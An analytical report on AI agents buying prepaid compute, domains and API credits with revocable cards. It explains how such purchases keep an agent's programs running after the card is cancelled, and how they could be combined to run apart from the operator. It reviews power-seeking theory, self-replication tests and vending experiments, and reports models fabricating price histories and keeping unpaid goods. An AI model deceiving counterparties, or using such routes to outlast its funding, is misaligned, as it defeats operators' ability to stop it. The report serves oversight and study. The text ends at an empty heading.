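# Prepaid compute, reserved capacity, domains and long subscriptions bought by AI agents with revocable funds

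## What stays paid for after an AI agent's payment card is cancelled

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, including purchases, with little or no human approval of each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it, funds it and may stop it. The operator gives the agent a payment credential (a card number, token or wallet key) with which it can spend the operator's money. The operator can revoke the credential at any time, after which the agent cannot use it for new purchases. Revocation does not undo earlier purchases, and some of these are prepaid services that last a long time, such as a year of server time, a ten-year domain registration, a balance of credits with an AI company or an annual software subscription. The buyer pays for a prepaid service before using it, and the service needs no further payment during its term.

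Agents can now buy these things with almost no human help. In April Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, announced that agents could open an account with it, start a paid subscription, register a domain and get the token needed to put software online. A person only has to grant permission and accept the terms of service. In August the finance company Mercury launched virtual cards for agents. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026), the agent can make purchases without anyone approving them, within a budget and a list of merchants that the company sets. A competitor, Ramp, issues similar cards.

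Mercury's help page *Agent cards* says that users can stop an agent by freezing or cancelling its card, which takes effect immediately and which the agent cannot reverse. This stops the agent's spending, but the agent may keep running, depending on what it has already bought.

### An example with invented prices

Suppose an operator gives an agent a card with a $600 limit for a task that should take 30 days. The task needs a server, which costs $50 a month or $360 for a year paid in advance. On day 1 the agent pays for the full year. It also registers a domain name for ten years at $12 a year and buys $100 of API credits so that its software can send requests to a language model. The total is $580, which is within the limit. On day 3 the operator cancels the card.

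The operator has saved $20. To see what else has changed, it helps to know what each purchase consists of.

A rented server is a computer in a provider's data centre that the customer controls over the internet. Its programs can run day and night, even when nobody is logged in. Customers who expect to need servers for a long time can buy reserved capacity, which means committing for a fixed term to computing power or a discounted price for it. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells Reserved Instances. AWS's *Reserved Instances for Amazon EC2 overview* defines these as a billing discount, lasting one or three years, on machines that the customer runs anyway. The customer pays all, part or none of the price upfront and cannot cancel the purchase, but may be able to exchange or sell it. AWS's buying advice adds that only reservations tied to a single data-centre zone hold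 capacity, while the others just lower the price. An agent that buys a Reserved Instance without starting a server therefore has a discount but nothing running.

A domain name is the readable address that leads to a computer on the internet. ICANN, which coordinates these names, explains in its *FAQs* that a customer registers one through a company called a registrar, under a contract, in steps of one year. At most ten years may be outstanding at a time. The recorded holder of the name is called the registrant. A domain is bought separately from the server it leads to, and the holder can point it at a different machine later. In the example, the domain outlasts the server by nine years.

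An API (application programming interface) lets one program use another. API credits are a prepaid balance that a customer draws down with each request, here to a language model. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* sets a minimum purchase of $5 and an expiry of one year, or 180 days for credits bought in Japan after 13 November 2026. It allows refunds only in narrow cases. Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* sets the same one-year expiry and allows no refunds. Credits can run out before they expire, depending on how fast they are spent. At $1 a day, $100 lasts 100 days, but it could be used up in an afternoon at a high enough rate.

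An annual subscription buys a service, such as cloud storage or a software licence, for a year at a time, and often renews automatically. Some customers pay for the whole year upfront. Others commit to the year but pay monthly, so a cancelled card affects them differently.

### Money, contract, account, key, program

Cutting off an AI agent involves at least five things, and cancelling its payment card acts directly on only one of them.

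A cancelled card refuses new charges, but payments it has already authorised still go through. Recurring payments may also carry over to a replacement card, according to the FCA, Britain's financial regulator. Disputing a charge is a separate step that can affect the service as well as the payment. When a customer disputes a payment for credits, OpenAI removes credits of equal value from the account. Disputes may not help much with an agent's own purchases, however. Mercury lets customers dispute agent-card charges through its standard process, but it holds them responsible for what their agents buy, much as it does for purchases by employees, and reserves its fraud procedure for theft by outsiders.

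Cancelling a recurring card payment does not necessarily end the contract behind it, the FCA warns, and the customer still owes whatever the contract requires. The same applies to bank debits in the United States, where a customer who wants to end a contract for a continuing service must also cancel with the company, according to *How do I stop automatic payments from my bank account?*, a guide from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator. Both regulators are advising consumers, and what a business owes depends on the wording of its contract, but cloud contracts can work the same way. A customer who takes a Reserved Instance with no upfront payment must pay AWS every month for the whole term, whether or not any machine uses the discount. The operator in the example, by contrast, owes nothing more, and the providers owe it a year of server time and ten years of domain registration.

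Services are tied to an account, which is the provider's record of a customer and what that customer holds. The account owner is whoever the provider recognises as entitled to close the account, recover it or change its credentials. A card is only a payment method attached to the account, and the account can stay open without one. OpenAI's *Canceling API pay-as-you-go service* says that even after cancelling the whole billing plan, a prepaid customer keeps access to the platform and can use up the remaining credits; only the automatic top-ups stop. Closing an account may not bring a refund. Anthropic, for example, does not refund credits bought for its Claude apps when customers delete their accounts.

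Cancelling a payment card does not revoke the keys to an account, which are the passwords, API keys and access tokens that let a person or program in. At AWS, temporary credentials expire after 15 minutes to 36 hours, but an ordinary user's credentials stay valid until someone disables or deletes them. An agent that had a long-lived key before the card was cancelled therefore still has it afterwards. Tools built for agents also keep these controls separate. Stripe Projects, the system behind Cloudflare's agent purchases, has one command to remove a service, another to replace its key and a third to change the spending limit.

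Finally, a program already running on a server does not need the key that started it, so an operator who only changes the keys leaves it running. AWS's *What can I do if I notice unauthorized activity*, written for customers whose accounts intruders may have entered, treats replacing the exposed keys as a separate task from finding and deleting machines and other resources that the customer does not recognise, in every region where AWS operates.

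### What still works on day 4

Applied to the example, and assuming that the operator has done nothing except cancel the card, the position is this:

| Purchase | Paid up to | What still works | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server, $360 | Day 365 | The server, every program on it, and the agent's login | Deleting the server or closing the account. A new login shuts the agent out but leaves its programs running |
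| Domain, $120 | End of year 10 | The name still leads to the server, and the agent can point it elsewhere | Changing the registrar login and redirecting the name, or asking the registrar to suspend it |
| API credits, $100 | The last cent, or one year | Requests to the language model | Deleting the API key or closing the account |
| Unspent limit, $20 | – | Nothing | The cancelled card has already ended it |

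The remaining paid term is the part of a prepaid term still to run when the funding stops. It is 362 days for the server and almost ten years for the domain, while the task had 27 days left.

A service can be paid for and still be useless to the agent. If the operator deletes the API key on day 3, the credits stay in the account, but the agent cannot spend them. Losing access matters much less for a server, because a program already running there needs no login to continue, even if the agent can no longer change or inspect it. A domain falls between the two. Without the registrar login, the agent cannot redirect the name, but visitors still reach the place it last pointed to. To work out what an agent has left, an operator needs to know how long each purchase stays paid for and who or what can still use it.

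The three purchases can also be combined to run an agent that doesn't depend on the operator's computers or card. A program on the rented server can send requests to a language model, pay for them from the credits and receive traffic through the domain. If the original agent ran on a machine in the operator's office, unplugging that machine would stop the original but not the program on the rented server.

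The parts of such an arrangement would run out at different times, probably starting with the credits. OpenAI turns on automatic top-ups by default when a customer sets up prepaid billing, but if the card has been cancelled, the top-up fails, the customer receives an email, and requests stop when the balance is gone. Access may continue briefly after the credits run out, and OpenAI tells customers not to rely on the balance as an instant limit. Once access ended, the server could run only software that does not need the paid model, until its prepaid year was up. The domain name would still be registered after that.

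The remedies in the table work only if the operator can get into the accounts or persuade a provider that it has the right to. If the agent opened an account with its own email address, persuading the provider may be the operator's only option.

### A limit on dollars and a limit on days

The operator in the example set a $600 limit, and the agent kept to it. But the limit applied only to money, and the operator also wanted to limit time.

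A spending limit restricts the length of a term less when the service is cheaper. If a service costs *p* dollars per month and the limit is *B* dollars, the longest term the agent can buy is *B*/*p* months, unless the provider sets a lower maximum. A $600 limit would cover 20 months of the server at $30 a month, the monthly equivalent of its annual price, though the provider sells only single months and years. The same limit would cover 50 years of a domain at $1 a month. ICANN's ten-year maximum prevents that for a single name, but the agent could register five names for ten years each.

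Lower limits over shorter periods help with expensive purchases. Under Stripe's arrangement with Cloudflare, an agent can by default spend at most $100 a month with any one provider. In the example, that limit would have blocked the $360 purchase of a year of server time, and the agent would have had to buy a month for $50 instead. Cancelling the card on day 3 would then have left 27 days of server time instead of 362. The same limit would have blocked a ten-year domain registration at $120, but the agent could have bought eight years for $96 and the other two the following month.

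A cap on duration might forbid any purchase whose paid term runs more than, say, 30 days past the end of the task. The agent could still rent the server by the month. It could not register a domain, since the shortest term on sale is a year, so the operator would have to make an exception for domains or register them itself. The rule suits credits badly, because their expiry date has little to do with how long they last. A small limit on the amount works better for them. In the example, one month of server, one year of the domain and the same $100 of credits would have cost $162.

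Card controls for agents mainly limit how much an agent can spend. Mercury offers daily, weekly and monthly limits. Stripe's service for creating such cards, documented in *Issuing for agents*, adds limits for each charge, restrictions by type of merchant, single-use cards and a system that lets the business approve or refuse every charge as it comes in. A single-use card can still buy a ten-year domain registration, because that takes one payment. Approving each charge could in principle catch such a purchase, but Stripe's sample approval request contains the amount, the merchant's name, category and location, and any labels the business attached to the card beforehand. It has no field for the length of the purchase, so $360 for a year of a small server looks the same as $360 for a month of a large one.

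Paying per use avoids this problem where sellers offer it. *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Cloudflare began a closed trial of a system in which an agent pays a small fee each time it uses an online service, instead of subscribing monthly. An agent that pays this way has no prepaid term left to run, so its next request fails once the operator withdraws the money.

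## Why an agent might buy a longer term than its task needs

The agent in the example paid $360 for a year of server time when one month at $50 would have covered its task. It may have been securing a resource for whatever came next, taking advantage of the cheaper monthly rate, or treating the budget as money that would soon be gone anyway. The operator has reason to care which it was, because a remedy for one motive may do less about another. Giving the agent credit for what it saves should stop it from using up a budget for no reason, but would do less about an agent preparing to lose its funding.

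### Computing power as a means to other ends

In an early version of the resource argument, Omohundro (2007) held in *The Basic AI Drives* that any sufficiently advanced AI system will tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently, whatever its goals, unless its designers counteract the tendency. Nick Bostrom later generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things that raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. His list includes resources, self-preservation and better technology. Computing power is special among resources because, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs*, an AI cannot run without it.

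A prepaid server seems to fit this argument well, but the same premises can also support thrift. The tendency towards efficient use that Omohundro describes counts against paying for eleven idle months. Arbel and colleagues, who propose companies owned by people and run by AIs, expect the AIs to look after a company's money carefully because they need it. Those companies keep what they save, while an agent with a revocable card may keep nothing. Whether the agent hoards server time or cash should depend heavily on whether it can keep unspent money.

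Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the informal thesis into mathematics. They modelled an agent that moves through a finite set of states. At each step it picks an action, lands in a new state and receives a reward that depends on the state. A reward that comes one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ lies between 0 and 1. They defined the power of a state *s* as

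POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V* is the maximum discounted reward that an agent can collect starting from *s*. *R* is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer influence, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. More options give the agent more power, even when its actual reward function is unknown. For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

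Their theorems compare actions by the options that follow. Suppose every option an agent would have after action A has a counterpart among its options after action B, and the agent can reach the states that follow each action only by taking that action. If the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, B will be the best action in at least as many of the shuffled versions as A. Another theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For most shuffles, such agents avoid ending up in any one particular state that they cannot leave, and Turner and colleagues conclude that they would tend to avoid shutdown. In a model of Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

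The theorems assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and acts optimally, which trained systems rarely do. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold in more realistic cases. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Does the theory cover a purchase that outlasts its funding?

The theorem about average reward does not directly explain why an agent would buy a longer term than its task needs. It concerns where an agent ends up in the very long run, and a server with a one-year term will have stopped by then. The one-year term would matter only if the agent used it to reach something that lasts, such as a copy of itself on a machine that somebody else pays for.

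The theorem about options applies only under some conditions. Leaving aside the domain and the credits, suppose the agent has $600. If it buys a month of server time, it has $550 left, and if it buys a year, it has $240 left. As long as the operator never withdraws the money, buying the month and keeping the cash leaves more options open, because the agent can still buy the year later or spend the money on something else.

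Suppose the operator is certain to cancel the card on day 3 and the agent has nothing else to buy before then. The $550 will be useless, so only the server time matters. An agent that bought the year can do everything that an agent that bought one month can, because it can delete the server early. When cancellation is possible but not certain, each purchase allows something the other does not, and the theorem does not apply.

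Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found the same kind of limit in a more general setting. His agents maximise expected utility and have random goals, meaning that any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as any reshuffling of it. One position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, plus others. Tarsney proved that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept some loss or risk to get there. He suggests that money, energy and computing power might have this effect, but calls the link tenuous because supposing that they help with every possible end requires considerable idealisation.

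But most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney concludes that it is then not always possible to rank the options by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. He thinks the argument is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, but a rented server gives an agent far less power than that.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is more sceptical. He also drew an agent's desires at random and asked which acts they would make rational. He proved that in any one-off decision, the desires are as likely to favour one act as another. This result has limited bearing on a prepaid server, whose value lies in later decisions. More broadly, he found no bias towards acquiring resources as such, but he found biases towards acts that leave less to chance and acts that allow more choices later. Prepaying for a year arguably does both, compared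 with a monthly payment that might fail. But the biases can be slight. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent has about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of choosing each of three acts.

Gallow also describes an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would only delay the delivery. A 30-day task with a clear end is much like this errand, so it is hard to see why the agent would buy a full year.

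An agent may not pursue a resource even when it would be useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) notes that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank to get it because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent might likewise value the server but value the operator's money more. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity, and much of his case is about how extreme that would be. That part applies poorly here, because spending an extra $310 within an approved limit takes no ruthlessness, so a much weaker tendency would be enough to produce it.

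His objections to counting reward functions do apply here. An agent that values shutdown above everything else will shut down, no matter how many agents with reshuffled versions of its rewards would not. The count is informative about real agents only if training could easily have produced those other versions, and developers do not assign rewards by shuffling. Turner and colleagues themselves note that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

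Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. By the counting argument, most agents should prefer to go there and stay. Either this is an easy fix for the shutdown problem, or the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do. The same issue arises with the server, because a modeller can represent its eleven idle months as one state or as thousands, changing the number of options without changing the server.

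The resource argument therefore supports a fairly narrow prediction. An agent has reason to prepay for computing power if it expects to lose its funding and has some use for the server afterwards. The theorems don't show that it would have such a use.

### The discount, and the chance of stopping early

An agent with no interest in its own future might still buy a one-year term because it costs $360, or $30 a month, while paying monthly costs $50. The longer term saves money only if the task lasts more than seven months.

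Let *m* be the monthly price, *P* the advance price for *N* months, and *h* the chance in each month that the task ends, for whatever reason. A customer who pays monthly always pays for the first month. They pay for the second with probability 1 − *h*, for the third with probability (1 − *h*)², and so on. The expected total is

*m* × [1 + (1 − *h*) + … + (1 − *h*)^(*N*−1)] = *m* × (1 − (1 − *h*)^*N*)/*h*

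The advance purchase is cheaper on average when *P* is below this figure. In the example, the expected monthly payments total about $460 if *h* is 5%, $359 if it is 10% and $233 if it is 20%. Buying the year for $360 therefore saves about $100 on average at 5% and costs about $127 more at 20%. The break-even point is just under 10%.

The formula assumes that nobody knows when the task will end, but the agent in the example had been told it would take 30 days. It should have spent $50, so buying the full year wasted $310.

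An agent could get this wrong without any ulterior motive, by ignoring the chance that its operator will cancel the task. Suppose that a longer task has a 5% chance each month of ending by itself and a separate 10% chance each month of being cancelled by the operator. An agent that counts only the first risk expects monthly payments to total $460, so it buys the year for $360 to save $100. With both risks, the task survives each month with probability 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, so *h* is 14.5%. The expected monthly payments then total $292, and the year costs $68 more than paying monthly. An agent that ignores both risks compares $360 with $600 and buys the year, expecting to save $240.

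The chance that a project will be cancelled gives its operator a reason to pay for a server monthly, since the server will be useless once the task stops. The same chance gives an agent that wants to keep running after the operator stops it a reason to buy a full year. Telling an agent that its project might close is therefore a useful test, because the warning would make an agent that wants to keep running more likely to buy the year and an agent acting for the operator less likely to.

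How low the risk has to be depends on the discount and the length of the commitment. These break-even points follow from the formula:

| Discount on the monthly price | Break-even chance of ending per month, one-year term | Three-year term |
|---|---|---|
| One-sixth (twelve months for the price of ten) | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 9.9% | 3.2% |
| 60% | 19.2% | 6.3% |

If a task has an 8% chance of ending each month, a three-year term at 60% off is a worse bet than a one-year term at 40% off. An agent that chooses by the size of the discount would still buy the three-year term.

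Hyperbolic, which rents out servers with graphics processors, offers a discount to customers who reserve a server for a fixed period, though its billing terms don't state a standard percentage. The customer pays the full price upfront and cannot end the reservation early. Customers with on-demand servers can end them whenever they like, and Hyperbolic may shut the servers down once the customer's balance runs out. The discount partly compensates customers for giving up the right to stop early, and an operator who may want to stop the agent should put some value on that right.

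Other discounts require a smaller upfront payment. *To Reserve or Not to Reserve* (Wang, Li and Liang, 2013) reports Amazon's prices from February 2013, when a small server cost 8 cents an hour on demand, or $69 upfront and 3.9 cents an hour with a one-year reservation. Over a year of continuous use, the reservation reduced the total from $701 to $411, a saving of 41%. The upfront fee paid for itself after 1,683 hours of use, or about 70 days. For a 30-day task, the reservation would have cost $97, compared with $58 on demand.

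In the example, the agent registered its domain for ten years at a flat $12 a year, so a discount doesn't explain the long term. It could have paid $12 now and $12 next year for the same name. However, a longer term can have advantages that the formula leaves out, such as protection against price increases or against forgetting to renew. With servers, it may also secure a machine that would otherwise be hard to get.

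### Money that will soon be worthless

The operator keeps whatever the agent does not spend under its limit, but the agent may have no reason to save money. If developers train or score it only on whether it completes tasks, a task that costs $162 counts the same as one that costs $580.

The shorter terms, at $162, would have left $438 of the limit unspent. Upgrading the server from a month to a year costs another $310, which fits within the limit. The operator pays that $310, but an agent that loses the card at the end of the task and gets no credit for savings gives up nothing by spending it.

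Let *v* be what the extra eleven months are worth to the agent, in dollars, and let λ be the value it places on a dollar that stays with the operator. The agent buys the year when *v* is greater than λ × $310. An agent that cares about the operator's money as much as the operator does has a λ of 1. If λ is 0, any possible use for the server, however unlikely, is enough for the agent to buy the year.

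Suppose the longer term would be useful only if the operator extended the task to a full year. Paying monthly costs $50 without the extension and $600 with it. A careful buyer would pay $360 in advance for the year only if the chance of an extension were above 56%. An agent that puts no value on unspent money, and cannot count on having a card next month, would do so at 1%. It might describe the purchase as prudent, and in a sense it would be, because the prepaid term would cover an extension even if the agent lost the card.

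A result in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) resembles this argument. In their model, an agent divides its resources among regions of the world to bring about the final state it values most. They call a course of action in one region a "cheap lunch" if it ties up some resources, eventually returns them all and produces new ones at some point. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to make them. They proved that if the agent does not care what happens in a region, and its main plan leaves enough resources unassigned for a cheap lunch there, it can add the cheap lunch to its plan and do no worse.

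The unspent $438 is only loosely like those unassigned resources. A year of server time does not give the money back, so buying it is not a cheap lunch. It would be one only if the agent were going to lose the money anyway, and in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, unassigned resources carry over to the next step. The proof also shows only that the agent does no worse, which leaves it indifferent. To prefer the longer term, the agent would need some possible use for the extra months, even an unlikely one.

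The expiring-budget argument rests on weaker assumptions than the resource argument. It assumes only that the agent sees no benefit in saving, like a government office whose unspent funds lapse at the end of the year. The agent doesn't have to care about surviving, or even foresee being stopped. The expiring-budget argument therefore seems the more likely explanation for an ordinary agent on an ordinary task, though this is a judgement about plausibility rather than a finding.

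### Pay monthly first, then buy

The break-even formula requires an estimate of *h*, and for a new kind of task there may be nothing to base it on. A customer can still limit overspending with a rule from the ski rental problem, in which a skier who does not know how many days they will ski must choose between renting skis each day and buying a pair. The rule is to rent until the rental payments reach the purchase price, and then to buy.

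Let *m* be the monthly price, *P* the advance price, and *k* the largest number of monthly payments that together do not exceed *P*, so that *km* ≤ *P* < (*k* + 1)*m*. The customer pays monthly for *k* months, then buys in advance if the task is still running. This rule never costs more than twice as much as the best choice the customer could have made knowing how long the task would run.

- If the task ends within *k* months, the customer has paid only for the months used, and no other plan would have cost less.
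- If the task lasts longer, the customer has paid *km* + *P*, which is at most 2*P*. Someone who had known this from the beginning would have paid at least *P*, because the monthly payments would have come to more.

The argument assumes that the prepaid term covers the rest of the task. In the example, an agent following the rule pays $50 a month for seven months, then $360 for a year if the task needs an eighth month. The total is $710 for any task lasting 8 to 19 months. For a task of 8 to 12 months, the lowest possible cost is $360, so the rule costs 1.97 times the optimum.

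When the individual payments are small, no fixed rule can guarantee a total below twice the cost of the best choice in hindsight, because the task might end immediately after the purchase. If the customer has already paid *x* in rent and the purchase price is *P*, the total is *x* + *P*. The best choice would have cost the smaller of *x* and *P*, so the total is at least twice that. This worst case occurs when an operator cancels a project the day after its agent has bought an annual plan.

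Real cloud customers have a harder problem than the skier. They need different numbers of servers at different times, their reservations expire, and they may still pay a reduced hourly rate after reserving. Wang, Li and Liang extended the rule to this case. The customer starts with only on-demand servers. Every hour, the customer looks back over a period as long as one reservation and calculates how much on-demand spending one more reserved server would have replaced. If this exceeds the break-even amount, the customer reserves one.

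Let α be the share of the on-demand rate that a customer still pays after reserving. Wang and colleagues proved that their rule costs at most 2 − α times as much as the best possible plan. The rule reserves a server only after the customer has already missed a saving, so it never makes more reservations than the best plan. They showed that its cost exceeds the best plan's by at most one reservation fee for each reservation in the best plan. Each fee is at most a share 1 − α of what the best plan spends per reservation, so the extra cost is at most 1 − α times the best plan's total cost, which gives the bound.

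With full prepayment, α is zero and the rule costs at most twice the optimum, the same bound as the skier's. At Amazon's 2013 prices, α was 0.49, so the rule cost at most 1.51 times the optimum. Picking the switching point at random lowers the bound on expected cost to e/(e − 1 + α) times the optimum, which is 1.58 times with full prepayment and 1.23 times at Amazon's prices. Without forecasts, these are the best guarantees possible for deterministic and randomized rules respectively.

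Wang and colleagues then simulated the rules on records of 933 users of a Google computing cluster over 29 days in May 2011. Because the records were short, they shrank the one-year reservation to about six days and billed by the minute instead of the hour. The table gives average costs, where 1.00 is the cost of using only on-demand servers.

| Users | Reserve for all demand | Pay first, then reserve | Random version |
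|---|---|---|---|
| Sporadic demand | 48.99 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Moderately variable demand | 1.25 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Steady demand | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 16.48 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Reserving everything cost steady users the least, but sporadic users who did so paid 49 times as much as they needed to. The gradual rule came close to the better choice in both groups. Workloads at Google in 2011 are only a rough stand-in for the tasks of AI agents. But an agent that needs a server for a month and then perhaps never again is much like a sporadic user, and sporadic users had almost nothing to gain from reserving.

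### The price of a ban on long terms

In the example, forbidding agents to buy more than a month at a time would make the operator pay at most $240 extra in a year. It would pay that much if the task ran for the full year, because twelve monthly payments would come to $600 instead of $360.

The ban's expected cost is usually lower. If the task has a 5% chance of ending each month, the ban costs $100 on average, because monthly payments average $460 and the longer term costs $360. At 10% or more, the ban costs nothing because paying monthly is already cheaper. For the 30-day task, it costs nothing and saves $310.

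A temporary ban on buying longer terms may be enough. An agent that followed the ski rental rule would pay monthly for the first seven months anyway, so a seven-month ban would not change its behaviour. By then the operator has seen the task run for seven months and can buy the longer term itself if that still makes sense, which it often won't. If the task is sure to end within the year, paying monthly for the remaining five months costs $250, while a full-year term costs $360.

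The calculation covers only price. It leaves out the value of guaranteed capacity, which may matter a great deal for scarce hardware, and the value to the operator of being able to stop the agent, which is the main reason for the ban.

### Telling the motives apart

The server purchase alone does not reveal why the agent made it. It came with a 40% discount, the operator could cancel at any time, and the agent had money left over, so all the explanations fit. They come apart when the conditions change:

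| Change in conditions | Agent that wants to keep computing power | Agent attracted by the discount | Agent with an expiring budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year costs as much as twelve single months | Still buys the year | Buys a month | Still buys the year |
| The operator warns that it will probably cancel | More likely to buy the year | Less likely, or no change if it ignores the warning | More likely to buy the year |
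| The agent's score includes the money it saves | May still buy the year | Little change | Buys a month |

The last row is the most useful for distinguishing an agent that wants to outlast its funding from one that sees no point in saving. If the agent still prepays when saving counts in its favour and there is no discount, it becomes more plausible that it wants to keep the server. The agent might also have made a mistake, or accepted an annual plan because the seller's website selected it by default. Experimenters can vary these conditions one at a time, which an operator looking at a single receipt cannot do.

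## Experiments on AI agents that hold money and resources

Researchers have tested whether agents can obtain computing power, given them simulated shops to run, and more recently let them spend real money from bank accounts. None of the experiments described here made an agent choose between a short and a long paid term for the same service, so their evidence on that choice is indirect. Agents can make such purchases, and some readily agree to commitments that people suggest. But agents given real money and a deadline left most of the money unspent.

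### Buying computing power in a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built RepliBench to measure the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. Its 20 tests cover obtaining a model's files and computing power, copying the model onto that computing power, and keeping it there. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing financial services' identity checks.

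AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The leading models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves or keeping their access.

The agent with the $600 card has an easier job, because its operator has already given it money and permission to spend it. Renting a server for a year takes no more skill than renting one for a month. The scores were still rising in 2025, and lack of ability is unlikely to stop a newer model. Prepaying for a year would also help with one part of keeping access, since nobody would have to renew the server.

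RepliBench's tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and AISI notes that even a perfect score would not mean that a model would try to replicate without being asked. Similarly, an agent's ability to buy a long subscription or reservation does not show that it would do so unasked. To learn what agents are inclined to buy, experimenters have to let them decide how to spend a budget.

### Simulated shops

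Vending-Bench, from the AI safety company Andon Labs, gives an AI agent money to run a simulated vending machine. In the original version, which Backlund and Petersson (2025) described in *Vending-Bench*, the agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, looked for suppliers online, ordered stock by email and set prices. Nine models did five runs each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But Claude's worst run ended with $476, and it sold nothing in at least one run.

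These agents bought goods rather than services, so their closest equivalent to a long prepaid term was a large stock. In Sonnet's most successful run, the stock kept growing. Judging from the logs, this appears to have been a mistake rather than hoarding, because when the machine ran low, the agent ordered new products instead of using the ones in storage. The scoring did little to discourage this, because unsold goods counted at their wholesale price.

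Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* removed that allowance. The agent has a simulated year and is told that only its bank balance at the end counts, so leftover stock and any service paid for beyond the last day are worth nothing. An agent that responds to this should let its stock run down towards the end of the year. The final weeks of each run could therefore indirectly test whether agents fit their purchases to the time they have left.

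Newer models earn much more than the early ones, although the two versions of Vending-Bench are too different to compare directly. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average on the second version, at $15,515. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which covers six runs per model, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

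All three models tested in September also deceived suppliers. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. The models apparently worked hard to improve the number they were judged on. An agent judged the same way would have a strong reason not to pay for eleven idle months of server time.

Other simulated businesses have the same limitation. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending benchmark, lists tests with online shops and a supermarket, and notes that such benchmarks mainly judge agents by their accumulated economic outcome. Saving money helps an agent's score, so these benchmarks reveal little about agents that get no credit for saving.

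These experiments offer slightly more evidence about discounts. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* reports that some agents in simulated competition coordinated their purchases to get bulk discounts from suppliers. So agents respond to a lower price for a larger quantity. But pooling orders lets each buyer get the discount without taking more than it can sell, which makes it a poor example of a discount leading to waste.

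Five runs may be enough to compare average profits when the differences are large, but they can easily miss occasional behaviour. If an agent overbuys in one run out of five on average, there is a 33% chance that five runs will include no case of it. An agent that recognises a simulation may also spend less carefully than it would with real money, or more carefully if it expects somebody to examine the results.

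### Real shops and their contracts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put an agent in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, about a month long, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and told it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The shop lost money. The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with better tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared in this phase.

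Anthropic gave neither agent a payment interface, so that a person would check each purchase, and the experiment therefore doesn't show what either would do with a payment card. The agents could still negotiate, however, and they nearly committed the shop to a deal months ahead. An engineer asked whether the shop would agree to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agents proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260, with one side paying the other if the market price turned out differently. Anthropic reports that neither agent saw a problem with this. They dropped the plan when another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

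This was a commitment rather than a prepaid service, and a customer suggested it, but it shows that an agent may accept a future obligation it didn't seek. None of the three motives is needed to explain it. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful, so they made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

Later shops gave agents more freedom. By June 2026 the vending agents were doing so well that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could do much better. Andon Labs also signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and handed the shop to an agent called Luna, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Luna had spent about $13,000 by the time it was published and could decide on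 supplier contracts. An agent running a café for Andon Labs also negotiated supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

A shop with a three-year lease needs supplies for as long as it is open, so even annual supplier contracts would have suited the task, though they might outlast an agent's funding. People, not the agent, took on the lease, which was the longest commitment. Luna also did not always pay in advance, since Blockworks reports that it paid the shop's painters after they finished the job. A better test of the motives would use a task that ends well before the longest term on sale.

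### Real money and a deadline

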